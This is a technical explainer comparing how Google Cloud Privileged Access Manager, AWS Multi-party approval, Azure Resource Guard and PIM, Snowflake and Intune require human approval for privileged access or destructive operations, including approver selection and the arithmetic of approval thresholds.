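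Requesters cannot approve their own requests, even if the entitlement lists them as approvers. Each user may have at most ten open grants under an entitlement, and no two may have the same scope.

A request for immediate access expires if the approvers do not decide within 24 hours, and the requester then has to submit a new one. Google Cloud automatically emails approvers who have accounts or groups in Cloud Identity, its directory service. A company whose staff sign in through an outside provider should enter the approvers' email addresses by hand, or some approvers may never be notified.

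### How the role appears and disappears

For each resource, IAM keeps an allow policy, which lists who holds which roles on it. Each entry, called a role binding, connects a role to one or more principals and can include a condition, such as a time limit. When a grant becomes active, Privileged Access Manager adds a binding with a time condition to the resource's allow policy, and it removes the binding when the grant ends.

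IAM checks the sensitive call as usual and finds a valid binding. Access therefore depends on edits to a shared list of bindings, and Google Cloud warns about two consequences.

A policy change takes time to reach all the systems that enforce it, so a requester may get an email announcing that the grant is active and still find that the first call fails. Removing the binding takes time too, but when a grant runs its full length, the time condition should shut off access on schedule even if the binding is still in the list. An administrator who revokes a grant early must wait for the change to spread, so revocation is not a reliable way to stop somebody within seconds.

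Tools that edit the same policy can also interfere with a grant. Many companies manage their policies with Terraform, a program that sets up cloud resources from text files. In its "authoritative" mode, Terraform makes the policy match the file, removing any entries the file doesn't list. If it runs during a grant, it can delete the temporary binding and cut off an engineer's access in the middle of a repair. Google Cloud recommends the non-authoritative mode, which leaves other entries alone.

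Manual edits are more worrying, because they could also leave someone with access for longer than the approver agreed to. If anyone changes a grant's binding outside the service, the service permanently marks that grant as externally modified. According to Google's reference, the service then "no longer has any certainty on the access a user has" through the grant. A security team would benefit from setting an alert for this mark and checking the policy by hand.

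Activation can also fail after approval. Privileged Access Manager edits policies through its own service account, and it cannot work on a resource if that account lacks a permission or a deny policy blocks the account. A failed activation is final, so the requester must submit a new request and get a new approval.

### Example: 45 minutes of storage administration

Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager* contains a sample entitlement and a matching sample request. The entitlement has these settings.

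| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Role | Storage Admin (`roles/storage.admin`) |
| Resource | The project `my-project` |
| Maximum duration | 3,600 seconds, or one hour |
| Approval | One, from Alex, who must give a reason |
| Requester's justification | Optional |

An engineer called Cruz requests 45 minutes of access at 01:17:04 UTC on April 5, 2024, with the justification "Renaming a file to mitigate issue #312". The request will expire after 24 hours. Alex approves it at 01:21:49 with the reason "Access allowed under existing policy".

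The service then adds a conditional binding to the policy of `my-project` that, in effect, gives Cruz the Storage Admin role until about 02:07. Cruz could not have requested access for more than an hour. The role applies only within the project because the administrator created the entitlement there.

In Google's sample response to the approval, the grant's state is `SCHEDULED`, not `ACTIVE`, although Cruz asked for immediate access. The scheduled time is the moment of approval. A program that requests immediate access should wait for `ACTIVE` and be ready to retry its first call because of the propagation delay.

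Cruz needs to rename one file but can administer all the storage in the project for 45 minutes. If an administrator knows in advance which storage bucket (a container for files) such repairs involve, they can add a condition to the role in the entitlement so that every grant covers only that bucket.

Conditions can also restrict the hours when a requester can use a role. Another of Google's samples allows use only when the hour is 8 or later. If a 45-minute grant started at 7:30 under that entitlement, the requester could use it only for the last 15 minutes.

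### Two levels of approval

For riskier roles, an entitlement can require approval at two levels, one after the other, with up to five approvals at each. The service emails the second-level approvers only when the first level is complete. The 24-hour limit runs from the original request, so a delay at the first level leaves less time for the second.

A single denial at either level ends the request, whereas an AWS team can usually still approve a request that one member rejects. Google's rule suits a company that worries more about wrongful access than about delay, but one approver who misreads a request can hold up an urgent repair until the requester asks again.

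The same person may be an approver at both levels but can approve only once, and that approval counts only at the level where they gave it. This can block a request, as Google's sample entitlement shows. It requires three approvals from a pool made up of Alex and a development team, then one more from Alex alone. If Alex approves at the first level, nobody can give the second-level approval.

Google Cloud warns that a request will stay "perpetually stuck" if a group has fewer members than the number of approvals required. Under its expiry rule, the request should lapse after 24 hours, but the requester gets no access either way. An administrator can unblock a pending request by changing the list of approvers, which takes effect immediately, but can add an approval level or change the number of approvals only when no requests are pending.

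Google Cloud's documentation is inconsistent about who can use these options. The August 2026 overview presents them as a normal part of the service, but the instructions for creating entitlements (January 2026) and for approvers (July 2026) describe the two-level workflow as a preview, open only to customers with the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center, Google's security monitoring product.

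The restriction still appears to hold, and the overview probably just leaves it out. As of September 4, 2026, Google Cloud's *View, update, and delete entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* required one of those tiers for a second level or for more than one approval at any level, and still labelled the feature a preview. Google Cloud's *Identity and Access Management* release notes date the start of the preview to September 26, 2025, and record no general release up to August 22, 2026. The stable version of the API, v1, supports only one level and one approval.

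Customers without a qualifying tier are therefore limited to approval by one person. An attacker who has taken over the requester's account still needs a second person's approval, but only has to deceive or compromise that one approver.

### Narrowing and scheduling a request

A requester can ask for only some of the entitlement's roles and add up to five resource filters, each of which specifies a resource name or a name prefix. According to Google Cloud's instructions from August 2026, this option is also in preview and requires the Premium or Enterprise tier. The service turns the filters into a condition on the role binding, so IAM enforces them on every call.

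Google's sample combines two filters, one matching a single storage bucket and the other matching names that begin with a path for virtual machines. The resulting condition requires both, so no resource could satisfy it. The sample may only be meant to show the format, but a requester who uses several filters should read the condition in the reply before relying on it.

Only the requester can narrow a request. Google's instructions give the approver two options, approve and deny, so an approver who finds a request too broad has to deny it and ask for a smaller one. In the example above, Alex could have denied the request and told Cruz to name the bucket, though a busy approver might not do this at one in the morning.

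If an entitlement covers a folder or organization, the requester can also ask for access to a single project within it. The web console automatically narrows the request to the project the requester has open. This helps limit the access people get through broad entitlements, which a central team might write for convenience. This feature is also in preview.

Scheduling, which entered preview on April 13, 2026, lets a requester ask for access up to seven days before it should begin. An engineer with maintenance planned for Sunday night can ask on Monday and get an answer during working hours. A scheduled request expires at its start time instead of after 24 hours, so approvers may have most of a week to decide, or only an hour if the engineer asks at the last minute.

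The approver decides on a scheduled grant before the access starts, and circumstances may change in the meantime. The outage may be over by Sunday, or the engineer may have moved to another team. Someone then has to cancel the grant, because the approval cannot be undone.

### Ending access early

Requesters can withdraw a request that is waiting for approval or its start time, and they can give up an active grant when they finish the work. Google Cloud suggests that organizations recommend this. If Cruz renames the file in three minutes and withdraws the grant, a thief who steals Cruz's credential 15 minutes later should not get the storage role with it. Withdrawal is also in preview. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager API* lists it only for the alpha and beta versions, so a program that uses the stable version has to let its grants run out.

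An administrator can revoke another user's grant, even before it starts, or revoke all active grants under an entitlement at once. Revoking requires a separate permission, so an approver who regrets a decision may need to find someone who has it. Changes to an entitlement apply only to later requests, so they don't end or shorten existing grants. If an administrator cuts the maximum duration from a week to an hour, a week-long grant that is already active keeps its original duration. The administrator also cannot delete an entitlement while it has active grants.

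As on Azure, changes that the requester has already made remain after the role is gone.

### The record of a grant

The final status shows how a grant ended, but not always whether the requester ever had access.

| Final status | What happened | Did the requester have access? |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | An approver refused | No |
| Expired | The approvals did not arrive in time | No |
| Activation failed | The service could not give the roles | No |
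| Ended | The approved period ran out | Yes |
| Revoked | An administrator stopped the grant | Possibly |
| Withdrawn | The requester gave it up | Possibly |

For the last two, an investigator can look at the grant's audit trail, which shows when access began and ended. If access never began, there is no audit trail. A separate timeline lists each approval or denial with the approver's name and reason.

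The service deletes a grant 30 days after it ends, whatever the outcome. Entries about it remain longer in Cloud Audit Logs, Google Cloud's central record of administrative activity, until their retention period ends. An investigator can use both sources to find out who had a role, when, why and with whose approval, but would need the storage service's own logs to find out which files Cruz accessed.

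Since September 26, 2025, emails about a grant's activation, failed activation or denial have omitted the approver's details, so requesters have to open the grant to find them.

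## Which operations can be put behind approval?

AWS and Microsoft each publish a list of operations that can require approval. Google Cloud has no such list, because its Privileged Access Manager applies approval to roles, and a role can include permission for almost anything on the platform. The table shows each service's coverage according to its provider's 2026 documentation.

| Service and date of documentation | What can require approval | What it leaves out |
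|---|---|---|
| AWS Multi-party approval, for AWS Backup (May 2026) | Creating a restore access vault; revoking that access; linking an approval team to a logically air-gapped vault; unlinking the team | Everything else in AWS Backup, including deleting backups |
| AWS Multi-party approval, for Payment Cryptography (May 2026) | Importing a root certificate; linking an approval team; unlinking the team | Importing any other kind of key |
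| Azure Resource Guard, for Recovery Services vaults (May 2026) | Mandatory: disabling soft delete or other security features; removing the guard's protection. Optional: stopping a backup and deleting its data; stopping a backup but keeping its data; weakening an item's protection; weakening a backup policy; getting the backup security PIN; disabling immutability | The live resource that the backup protects |
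| Azure Resource Guard, for Backup vaults (May 2026) | Mandatory: disabling soft delete; removing the guard's protection. Optional: deleting a backup instance | The live resource that the backup protects |
| Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager (August 2026) | Access to any predefined or custom role, or to the basic roles Admin, Writer and Reader, on a project, folder or organization | The legacy basic roles Owner, Editor and Viewer; services without fine-grained IAM permissions |

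### AWS: seven operations

AWS last published the documentation for this service on May 21 (AWS, 2026). On May 27, it extended the emailed voting code to approvals for logically air-gapped vaults (AWS, 2026). That change added no protected operations, and AWS does not appear to have added any since.

Amazon Quick, AWS's AI and data-analysis product for office staff, has a newer approval feature that is separate from Multi-party approval. Administrators can require approval before a user shares assets such as knowledge bases and custom chat agents, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports approval policies for sharing* (2026).

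Four of the seven protected operations only link or unlink approval teams. The other three are opening access to a vault, revoking that access and importing a root certificate. AWS's *AssociateMpaTeam*, the reference page for linking a team in Payment Cryptography, lists root certificate import as the only action a company can link to a team, so `ImportKey`, the call that imports the certificate, needs no vote when it imports another kind of key.

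AWS's list of operations that can be put behind approval includes none that delete a database, a file store or a virtual machine. A standalone account cannot use the service, because the service requires both IAM Identity Center and AWS Organizations.

### Azure: backups only

The security administrator can turn off approval for the optional operations in the table but not for the mandatory ones. According to Microsoft, this choice applies to every vault linked to the guard, so a company that wants different coverage for two vaults needs two guards.

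"Weakening" a policy here means keeping backups for less time or making them less often. A company that backs up a database weekly instead of daily could lose up to a week of changes in an accident. The security PIN belongs to Microsoft's agent for backing up Windows machines.

Microsoft's overview lists eight operations that a guard can cover on a Recovery Services vault, but its training module lists eleven. The three additions are changing the vault's encryption settings, deleting the container that holds an on-premises server's backups, and restoring from a backup. The longer list is probably the current one, because Microsoft's best-practice guide for Azure in China also says that a guard can cover restores and encryption changes. The list has also grown before, from the six operations that Raghuvanshi announced in 2022. A security administrator can check the current list on the "Protected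 operations" tab when creating a guard.

Restore is the only optional operation that is off by default. A restore doesn't delete anything from the backup, but it creates a copy of the company's data, which someone could put where unauthorized people can read it. The guide for Azure in China therefore recommends treating restores as critical operations. A company that follows this advice will also need a second person's approval to recover from an outage, so it should have someone available to approve restores at night.

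The list for Backup vaults is much shorter. Microsoft's setup instructions name only three protected operations, and an administrator can switch off protection for just one of them, deleting a backup instance. A company that uses both kinds of vault may therefore find that the guard covers an operation on one but not on the other.

A guard also has no effect on a vault that isn't linked to it. Azure Policy, a service that checks resources against an organisation's rules, has ready-made rules for finding unlinked vaults. These rules only report the vaults, so someone still has to read the results and link them.

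### Google Cloud: almost any role

In Privileged Access Manager, an administrator can offer any of Google's predefined roles or build a custom role from individual permissions. A company that tags its production systems could use IAM conditions to require approval for access to those systems but not to its test systems.

Google Cloud's service works only with products that support granular access through IAM, because it relies on IAM conditions to make access temporary. It also excludes the Owner, Editor and Viewer roles, which are old and very broad. A company that wants to require approval for its project owners' access must therefore give them a different role, such as the newer Admin role or, better, something narrower.

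### Five operations compared

Suppose a company runs a production database on one of the three platforms, encrypts it with a key the company controls, and keeps copies in the provider's backup service. The table shows whether the company could require approval on each platform for five operations that might seriously harm the company. "Role" means the company can require approval for access to a role that permits the operation, but not for the operation itself.

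| Operation | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the production database | No | Role, through PIM | Role | Deletion protection |
| Delete its backups | No | Yes, in a linked vault | Role | Immutable retention, soft delete |
| Shorten backup retention | No | Yes, in a linked Recovery Services vault | Role | Immutable retention |
| Schedule the encryption key for destruction | No | Role, through PIM | Role | A waiting period in which someone can cancel |
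| Change an IAM policy | No | Role, through PIM | Role | Organisation-wide limits on permissions |

On AWS, a principal with the necessary IAM permission can delete a database alone, once any deletion protection is off. The same is true on Azure, even if a Resource Guard protects every backup of that database, because Microsoft excludes operations on the live resource from the guard's scope. The company can still recover from the protected backups, but if the last one ran at midnight and someone deletes the database at 5 p.m., it can lose 17 hours of data.

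Access approval can cover this deletion. On Google Cloud, an administrator could create a custom role for deleting databases, remove that permission from everyday roles, and offer the custom role for 30 minutes at a time. If the database service supports conditions on resource names, the role could also be limited to one database. This comes close to approving a single operation, but customers must do careful work that AWS does for them when it adds an operation to its list. Azure customers can do something similar with PIM, which can require approval for roles on many kinds of resource and does not need a Resource Guard.

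Of the three providers, only Azure can check for a second person's permission when someone tries to delete a backup. This check covers only backups in the vault, so it doesn't protect a copy that an engineer has exported to ordinary file storage.

Microsoft rates the security of backups on a four-step scale. A vault with only multi-user authorization scores "Fair", and one with soft delete or locked immutability scores "Good". "Excellent" requires multi-user authorization together with a soft delete or immutability setting that nobody can reverse. This ranking seems right, because approvers can make mistakes, and soft delete keeps the data recoverable after a mistaken approval, for 14 days by default.

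**Shortening retention** can cause backups to expire without anyone deleting them directly. If a company cuts its retention period from 90 days to seven, it can lose its older backups and may not notice until it needs one. For a Recovery Services vault, Azure can require approval when an administrator shortens the period in a policy or moves a database to a policy with a shorter period. Microsoft's setup instructions for Backup vaults do not mention either change.

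An immutable Azure Backup vault blocks some operations outright. Microsoft's *Manage Azure Backup Immutable vault operations* uses reducing retention as its example. If immutability is on but not locked, someone with the Backup Contributor role can turn it off and then reduce retention, unless a Resource Guard covers the first step. A company cannot cancel an Azure subscription that contains a locked vault.

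**Destroying the encryption key.** Encrypted data is unreadable without its key, so losing the key can be as bad as losing the data. *Recovering Azure Backup Failures After Key Vault Deletion*, a support page from the backup vendor Druva, describes a less drastic case in which Azure backups fail after the deletion of the key vault, the separate store that holds the encryption keys. The page lists the typical causes as accidental deletion, automated clean-up and scripts that target resources that only seem unused. Azure keeps a deleted key vault for 90 days by default, so the company can usually restore it if it notices in time.

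A Resource Guard does not cover this deletion, although, according to the longer list, it can cover a change to the backup vault's own encryption settings. A company can avoid the risk for its Azure backups by letting Microsoft manage the keys, which is the default, but some companies' regulators require them to control their own keys. AWS and Google Cloud make customers schedule a key's destruction, which leaves time to cancel it if someone notices.

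A company can require approval for a role that lets its holder change IAM policies. Such a role is not well suited to temporary access, because someone who holds it for an hour can use it to give someone a permanent role.

On AWS, the main alternative is a service control policy. It can stop an account's administrators from making certain changes, but it doesn't send individual changes to a second person for approval.

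### Permissions that people already hold

Access approval works only if the caller doesn't already have the permission, a weakness the table doesn't show. Permissions that a principal always holds are called standing permissions, and they matter differently on each platform.

On Google Cloud, suppose an administrator creates an entitlement that requires a senior engineer's approval for a role that allows deleting databases. One of the eligible requesters already has that role, granted two years ago on the folder that contains the project. When this requester deletes a database, IAM allows the call because of the old role binding. The requester has no reason to request a grant, so the senior engineer receives no email and Privileged Access Manager has no record of the deletion. The entitlement is configured correctly but has no effect on this requester.

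Permanent access can also come from group membership, a role on the whole organization or a legacy role such as Owner. Besides creating an entitlement, the administrator therefore has the harder task of finding every principal that permanently holds the same permission and removing it from them. Google Cloud's IAM recommender helps by identifying excessive permissions. The company can convert a permanent role into an entitlement instead of removing it, which makes the change easier to accept because people who occasionally need the role can still get it. Afterwards, the administrator should try the operation without a grant and check that it fails, as Microsoft recommends for Resource Guard.

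In Azure, permanent roles also let people bypass approval. Someone with a permanent role on the Resource Guard can perform the operations it protects without requesting access through Privileged Identity Management (PIM), and someone whose permanent role on a database allows deletion can delete it without going through PIM.

AWS's design avoids the problem for the operations on its list, because they require a vote whatever permissions the requester already holds. For other operations, only permanent permissions matter, and a company's only option is to grant fewer of them to fewer principals. A new AWS call, `GetScopedCredentials`, may help with programs. It reduces the permissions of existing temporary credentials so that, in AWS's example, an AI agent can work with less access than the session that started it.

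A company can use role assignments to limit destructive operations before it requires any approvals. In Microsoft's training module, Contoso gives the Backup Contributor role to two named administrators. Its backup scripts run under a service account with the Backup Operator role, which can start backups and restore data but cannot delete backups or disable soft delete. Only the two administrators can request a destructive operation, and someone who steals the scripts' credentials cannot perform one. That person could still restore data unless the security administrator has turned on the guard's optional check for restores.

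### Snowflake: approving changes to security settings

Two other products show that approving individual operations can be practical for more than the rare cases AWS's short list might suggest. One is Snowflake, whose approval service became generally available in August 2026. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* lists 13 protected operations in three groups.

| Group | Protected operations |
|---|---|
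| Administration | Changing the approval rules; disabling multi-factor authentication or resetting passwords; managing customer-held encryption keys; granting or revoking administrative roles; changing AI guardrails; changing data retention |
| Policies | Changing network, session, authentication or password policies |
| Sign-in and integration | Changing any of three kinds of connection to outside identity and access systems |

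Snowflake can require approval for three operations similar to those in the test above: changing data retention, activating or deactivating a customer-held encryption key, and granting a powerful role. AWS's service covers none of the equivalent operations. Snowflake can also require approval for changes to the guardrails of Cortex, its set of AI features, so a company can prevent one administrator from loosening them alone.

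The list does not include deleting a table or a database. The retention setting protects data indirectly, because it determines how long Snowflake keeps earlier versions for recovery. Like Azure's guard, Snowflake's service protects the means of recovery more than the live data.

When a requester runs a protected statement, Snowflake blocks it and returns an error with a request number. The requester adds a justification, and the approvers vote. One rejection ends the request. After approval, the requester must run exactly the same statement again within three days. The approvers therefore agree to a specific change, as on AWS, but the requester chooses when it happens, as on Azure.

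Snowflake requires two approvals by default. A requester who is on the list of approvers can provide one of them, so one other person still has to agree. But an administrator can lower the minimum to one, which would presumably let that requester approve the change alone. Snowflake recommends at least two approvals for every rule.

The service has unusually thorough safeguards against tampering. Every policy must require approval for changes to the approval rules and to the single sign-on system, since whoever controls sign-in could pose as an approver. Snowflake also blocks the deletion of any user who is currently an approver and requires approval to reset an approver's password through SQL. In an emergency, such as a policy locking out the legitimate administrators, Snowflake's support staff can intervene after a formal request.

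### Intune: approving changes to devices

Microsoft Intune, which organisations use to manage laptops and phones, has a feature called Multi Admin Approval. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* lists eight kinds of resource the feature can protect: apps, compliance policies, configuration policies, device actions, roles, scripts for Windows devices, tenant settings for device categories, and the approval policies themselves.

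Device actions include wiping a device, whereas AWS's list has no plainly destructive operations of this kind. Role protection covers changes to permissions and to administrator group membership. According to Microsoft, Intune enforces approval in both its web console and its APIs, so a script also needs approval to wipe a device.

Intune's rules are stricter than Snowflake's in that administrators can never approve their own requests, even if they hold the most powerful role in the organisation. As in Snowflake, the requester has to come back after approval, which in Intune means pressing "Complete". A request expires if nobody acts on it within three days. Intune sends no notification when a request arrives or its status changes, so Microsoft advises anyone with an urgent request to contact the approvers directly.

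Wider coverage is easier to achieve in both products than in AWS, because each company built approval into one product rather than a large collection of separate services, but it also creates problems. Once an organisation protects roles in Intune, every role change needs approval, including the role assignments that the approvers themselves need. If those assignments are not yet in place, there may be nobody who can approve the change that would create an approver. Microsoft therefore advises setting up the approvers and all other policies first, and protecting roles last.

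## Who can approve, and how are approvers chosen?

Someone must name the approvers before any of these services can hold a request for approval. On AWS, an administrator invites a team, which must then agree to any changes in its membership. On Azure and Google Cloud, an administrator can change the approvers without their agreement.

| | AWS | Azure, through PIM | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
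| Who can be an approver | Users in IAM Identity Center | Users and groups in Microsoft Entra | Users and groups; also service accounts and agent identities, if an administrator allows them |
| How many to name | 3 to 20 | Microsoft advises at least two | Up to 20 users or groups for each approval |
| Approvals needed | At least two | One | One, or up to five at each of two levels in the preview |
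| Who can change the approvers | An administrator, with the team's approval | An Owner or User Access Administrator of the guard | An administrator of the entitlement |
| Can requesters approve their own requests? | AWS states no rule | No | No |

### AWS: an invited team

An administrator creates the team from the organisation's management account and picks the approvers from the users in IAM Identity Center. AWS's *Create an approval team* specifies a minimum of three approvers and a minimum threshold of two, so no approver can decide alone. AWS also limits a team to 20 approvers and an account to ten teams.

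Everyone on the list has to accept the invitation within 24 hours. If one person declines, the team becomes inactive, and the administrator has to edit the list and try again. This could be tedious with 20 people, but it means nobody becomes an approver without knowing.

When the team votes to add new approvers, the new approvers must also accept their invitations. The change can therefore take up to 48 hours, with 24 for the vote and 24 for the invitations. The team keeps working unchanged during that time. An administrator can propose only one change at a time.

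AWS's documentation describes requester and approver as separate jobs but does not say whether a requester who belongs to the team can vote on their own request. The requester calls AWS as an IAM principal, while the approver signs in to the portal as an Identity Center user, so AWS may not recognize that they are the same person. The minimum threshold still requires at least one other approver to agree. A company that wants two people besides the requester to agree should keep likely requesters out of the team or raise the threshold.

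### Inactive approvers and test approvals

AWS considers an approver inactive if they have failed to respond in two or more sessions, or if they cannot respond because their account has been disabled or deleted. AWS's *Team health for Multi-party approval* adds that a team can become unhealthy if an approver has not responded to a session in the last 90 days. AWS emails the administrator a monthly report of teams with inactive approvers.

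A team that guards a backup vault may receive no requests for years, so its administrator could learn little from past votes about whether the approvers are still active. In March 2026, AWS added test approvals, which it calls baselining. The administrator selects the whole team or particular approvers, and AWS opens an approval session for them, as AWS's *Baseline an approval team* explains. The approvers respond in the portal, and the administrator can then see when each was last active. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends a test every 90 days.

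A test can also reveal problems other than departures. For example, the administrator may have picked the wrong person from the list, and that person may have accepted without understanding why. Replacing an unresponsive approver requires the team's approval, so it is important to run the test while enough of the other approvers still respond.

### One-time codes

An administrator of IAM Identity Center can reset an approver's credentials and then sign in as that approver. An administrator who did this to enough approvers could reach the approval threshold alone. On February 2, 2026, AWS gave this kind of impersonation as its reason for requiring a one-time code with each vote. It said an administrator might also impersonate approvers by changing the sign-in endpoints.

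The approver can read the whole request before AWS asks for a code. When they submit their vote, AWS emails a six-digit code to their registered address in Identity Center. They have ten minutes and up to three attempts to enter it, and can request a new code if it expires or the email does not arrive.

On May 27, AWS announced that the codes now applied to votes on logically air-gapped vaults, including votes in sessions that were already open. The gap between the two announcements is odd, because AWS Backup was the only service with protected operations in February. The codes may at first have covered only votes on the teams themselves, but AWS doesn't explain the gap.

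AWS also strongly recommends that companies manage their users in an external identity provider, a separate sign-in system that Identity Center relies on. The Identity Center administrator then has no control over the approvers' passwords. This seems better than the codes because it removes the opportunity for impersonation, but it works only if different people run the two systems.

### Azure: whoever controls the guard

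Anyone who can give the backup administrator a suitable role on a Resource Guard can act as an approver. The guard has no list of approvers. If the security administrator grants roles by hand, they are the approver, and no second approver checks their decision.

A company that uses PIM can name users or groups as approvers for the Backup MUA Operator role. Microsoft advises selecting at least two, mainly to spread the work, but only one needs to approve a request. Practical 365's *Don't Assign Privileged Roles without Oversight*, an article for Microsoft administrators, describes the process for a powerful directory role. Any approver can approve or deny the request but must give a reason, and after an approval, all approvers receive an email naming the person who decided. A second approver can therefore fill in for the first, and may notice a bad decision afterwards.

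According to Microsoft, only an Owner or a User Access Administrator of the resource can change its role settings in PIM, which include the list of approvers and whether approval is required. People in either role can also grant access directly, so PIM approval restricts the backup administrator but not the people who control the guard.

Under Microsoft's instructions for directory roles in PIM, approvers cannot approve their own requests, and service principals cannot approve any requests. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), the first rule also applies to roles on Azure resources. A user of Azure's management API had received the error "Request doesn't allow Self-Approval" and was told that another approver had to act, even if the requester was on the list of approvers.

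The ban applies only to requests that need approval in PIM, so it has no effect if the security administrator leaves the approval requirement off, or if one person controls both the guard and the vault.

### Google Cloud: names in the entitlement

In Google Cloud, an administrator lists the approving principals in the entitlement. Each approval can have up to 20 principals, but a group counts as one, so far more than 20 people may be able to approve. Whoever manages a listed group's membership can therefore influence who can approve, even without permission to edit the entitlement.

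The administrator can replace the listed approvers even while a request is pending, so an administrator who expects to dislike their decision can have someone else make it.

Google Cloud does not let requesters approve their own requests, but two colleagues can approve each other's. In one of Google Cloud's sample responses, Alex approves a request from Cruz, and in another, Cruz approves one from Alex. This is acceptable in itself and may be unavoidable in a small company, but two engineers who always approve each other's requests may stop reading them. NIST's advice to rotate the duty also applies here.

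### Programs as approvers

By default, service accounts and agent identities cannot approve requests on Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings* describes a switch, "Enable Agent Identity and Service Account as Approvers", that lets them do so. The switch also allows approvals by identities from workload identity pools, which are for programs that run outside Google Cloud.

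In Google Cloud's main example, an engineer requests access and gives a ticket number. A program using a service account looks up the ticket in the company's tracking system and approves the request if the ticket is valid. This saves an approver from doing a dull check by hand at night. Google Cloud also suggests using AI agents as "intelligent approvers" in multi-level workflows, but doesn't specify what they should examine.

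Changing the setting requires the PAM Settings Admin role on the organization. Folders and projects inherit the setting unless an administrator overrides it there, so a company could allow automated approvals in its test projects and keep them off in production. Even with the setting on, a program can approve requests only if an administrator has added it to an entitlement as an approver.

If a company turns it off again, programs can no longer approve the requests that depend on them, and any entitlement whose only approvers are programs stops working. The company should add people as approvers to those entitlements first.

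A Google Cloud entitlement can list both a person and an AI agent as approvers. If it requires only one approval, the first to respond decides. That will usually be the agent, so the person may never see the request. Customers with access to the preview of two-level approval can avoid this by putting the agent at the first level and a person at the second. The agent can then reject requests without a valid ticket, and the person reviews the rest.

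The ban on self-approval does not stop engineers from approving their own requests through a program they maintain. The engineer and the program are different principals, so the request satisfies the rule even though the engineer controls the program. A company that uses automated approval should therefore give control of the program to a team that never requests access through it.

### The arithmetic of thresholds

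The threshold should be low enough for the team to act on legitimate requests, but high enough that an attacker would find it hard to collect the required approvals. If the approvers are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance that the team or an attacker will reach the threshold.

If a team of three needs two approvals, and each approver is independently reachable in time with probability 0.9, the team can act 97.2% of the time. All three approvers are reachable with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and exactly two are reachable with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243, which add up to 0.972.

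The same calculation works for attacks. If an attacker controls each approver's account with probability 0.05, the chance of controlling at least two of the three is 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.73%. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.05 are illustrative, and a real company would have trouble estimating its own.

| Approvals needed | Team can act | Attacker can reach the threshold |
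|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 of 2 | 99% | 9.75% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 2 of 20 | Almost 100% | 26.4% |

A 3-of-5 team does better than a 2-of-3 team on both counts, but it takes more of people's time because three approvers must read each request instead of two.

The 3-of-3 team is the hardest to attack, but it fails to act more than a quarter of the time because one absence is enough to stop it. This is why AWS recommends a threshold below the size of the team. If a 3-of-5 team loses two approvers and doesn't replace them, its chance of acting drops from 99.1% to 72.9%, the same as the 3-of-3 team's. Its settings still show five approvers, but a test approval would reveal that two are missing.

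The single-approval rows apply to PIM and Google Cloud's standard workflow. Each extra approver makes it more likely that someone will answer, but also gives an attacker another account to try. The attacker's chance of success is more than four times as high with five approvers as with one. A company that needs only one approval should keep the list short, perhaps two or three people, and be wary of naming a large group.

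AWS customers can make a similar mistake, because AWS allows a team of 20 with a threshold of two. An attacker would have about a one-in-four chance of controlling enough of those accounts, the highest of any team in the table. The threshold should usually rise when an administrator adds approvers.

An attacker also needs a requester's credential to make a request. If the requester is on the approval team and the service counts their vote, stealing both of that person's identities gives the attacker the first approval. In a 2-of-3 team, the attacker then needs only one of the two remaining accounts. The chance of having at least one of those is 9.75%, compared with 0.73% for having at least two of all three.

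### When approvers are not independent

These percentages apply only if approvers are absent or lose their accounts independently of one another. In most companies these events are not independent, because all the approvers sign in through the same identity provider. An attacker who controls the provider can sign in as any of them.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling the shared provider, and the earlier figures hold otherwise. The chance that the attacker can reach the threshold rises from 0.73% to about 1.7% for a 2-of-3 team, and from 0.12% to about 1.1% for a 3-of-5 team. The two extra approvers now reduce the risk by about a third, rather than by a factor of six. Even a team of 20 with a threshold of 15 could not get below 1%, because breaking into the provider alone is enough to reach the threshold.

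The provider can also fail without an attack. If someone deletes the IAM Identity Center instance that a company uses for its approvers, none of its approval teams can vote. The company then has to create a new instance with new users and ask AWS Support to recover the teams.

A shared administrator creates the same weakness as a shared provider. An administrator who can reset every approver's password may be able to cast all their votes, even if the approvers work in different departments. AWS's one-time codes make this harder because they also require access to each approver's email.

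How much the codes help depends on who runs the email system. In many companies, the same administrators manage sign-in and email, or employees use one password for both. An attacker who takes over that system can get both the password and the code. A mailbox that several approvers share is worse, since anyone who can open it can read every code sent there.

AWS approvers also need working email, because they can't vote on a request without an emailed code. AWS advises giving them the portal's URL through another channel, but that only lets them find and read a request when the notification is late. An attack could well take down the company's email, so approvers need email addresses outside that system.

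AWS recommends a separate identity provider for a recovery organisation. It needs to hold only the approvers' accounts, so a team of five has five accounts to maintain. This takes much less work than running a second sign-in system for the whole company, and the separate provider removes the largest shared dependency. On Azure, a separate account for the guard's owner in a second tenant serves the same purpose.

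### Choosing the people

Separate administration is a reason to choose approvers outside the requester's team, with accounts that other people manage. But an approver also needs to know the resource. Someone in the finance department may be independent of the database team but not know whether a database is still in use. In one of Google Cloud's samples, an approver denies an emergency request less than two minutes after it arrives, with the reason "Outage already resolved", an answer that only someone following the outage could have given.

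The people who know a resource best usually work with the requester, so it is hard to find approvers who are both knowledgeable and independent. Written criteria can partly make up for an outsider's lack of knowledge. AWS recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a valid reason to recover a whole organisation's backups, so that approvers can check a request against a list even if they don't run the systems.

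Approvers in the same office sleep at the same time and take the same public holidays, so they are more likely to be unavailable together than the arithmetic above implies. In another of Google Cloud's samples, a request for "Emergency service for outage" arrived at 03:08 and was approved at 23:01, almost 20 hours later. The times are probably arbitrary, but a company whose approvers all live in one time zone could easily lose several hours this way. Having approvers in two or three time zones would reduce the delay, and so would a formal on-call duty, even in a company with one office.

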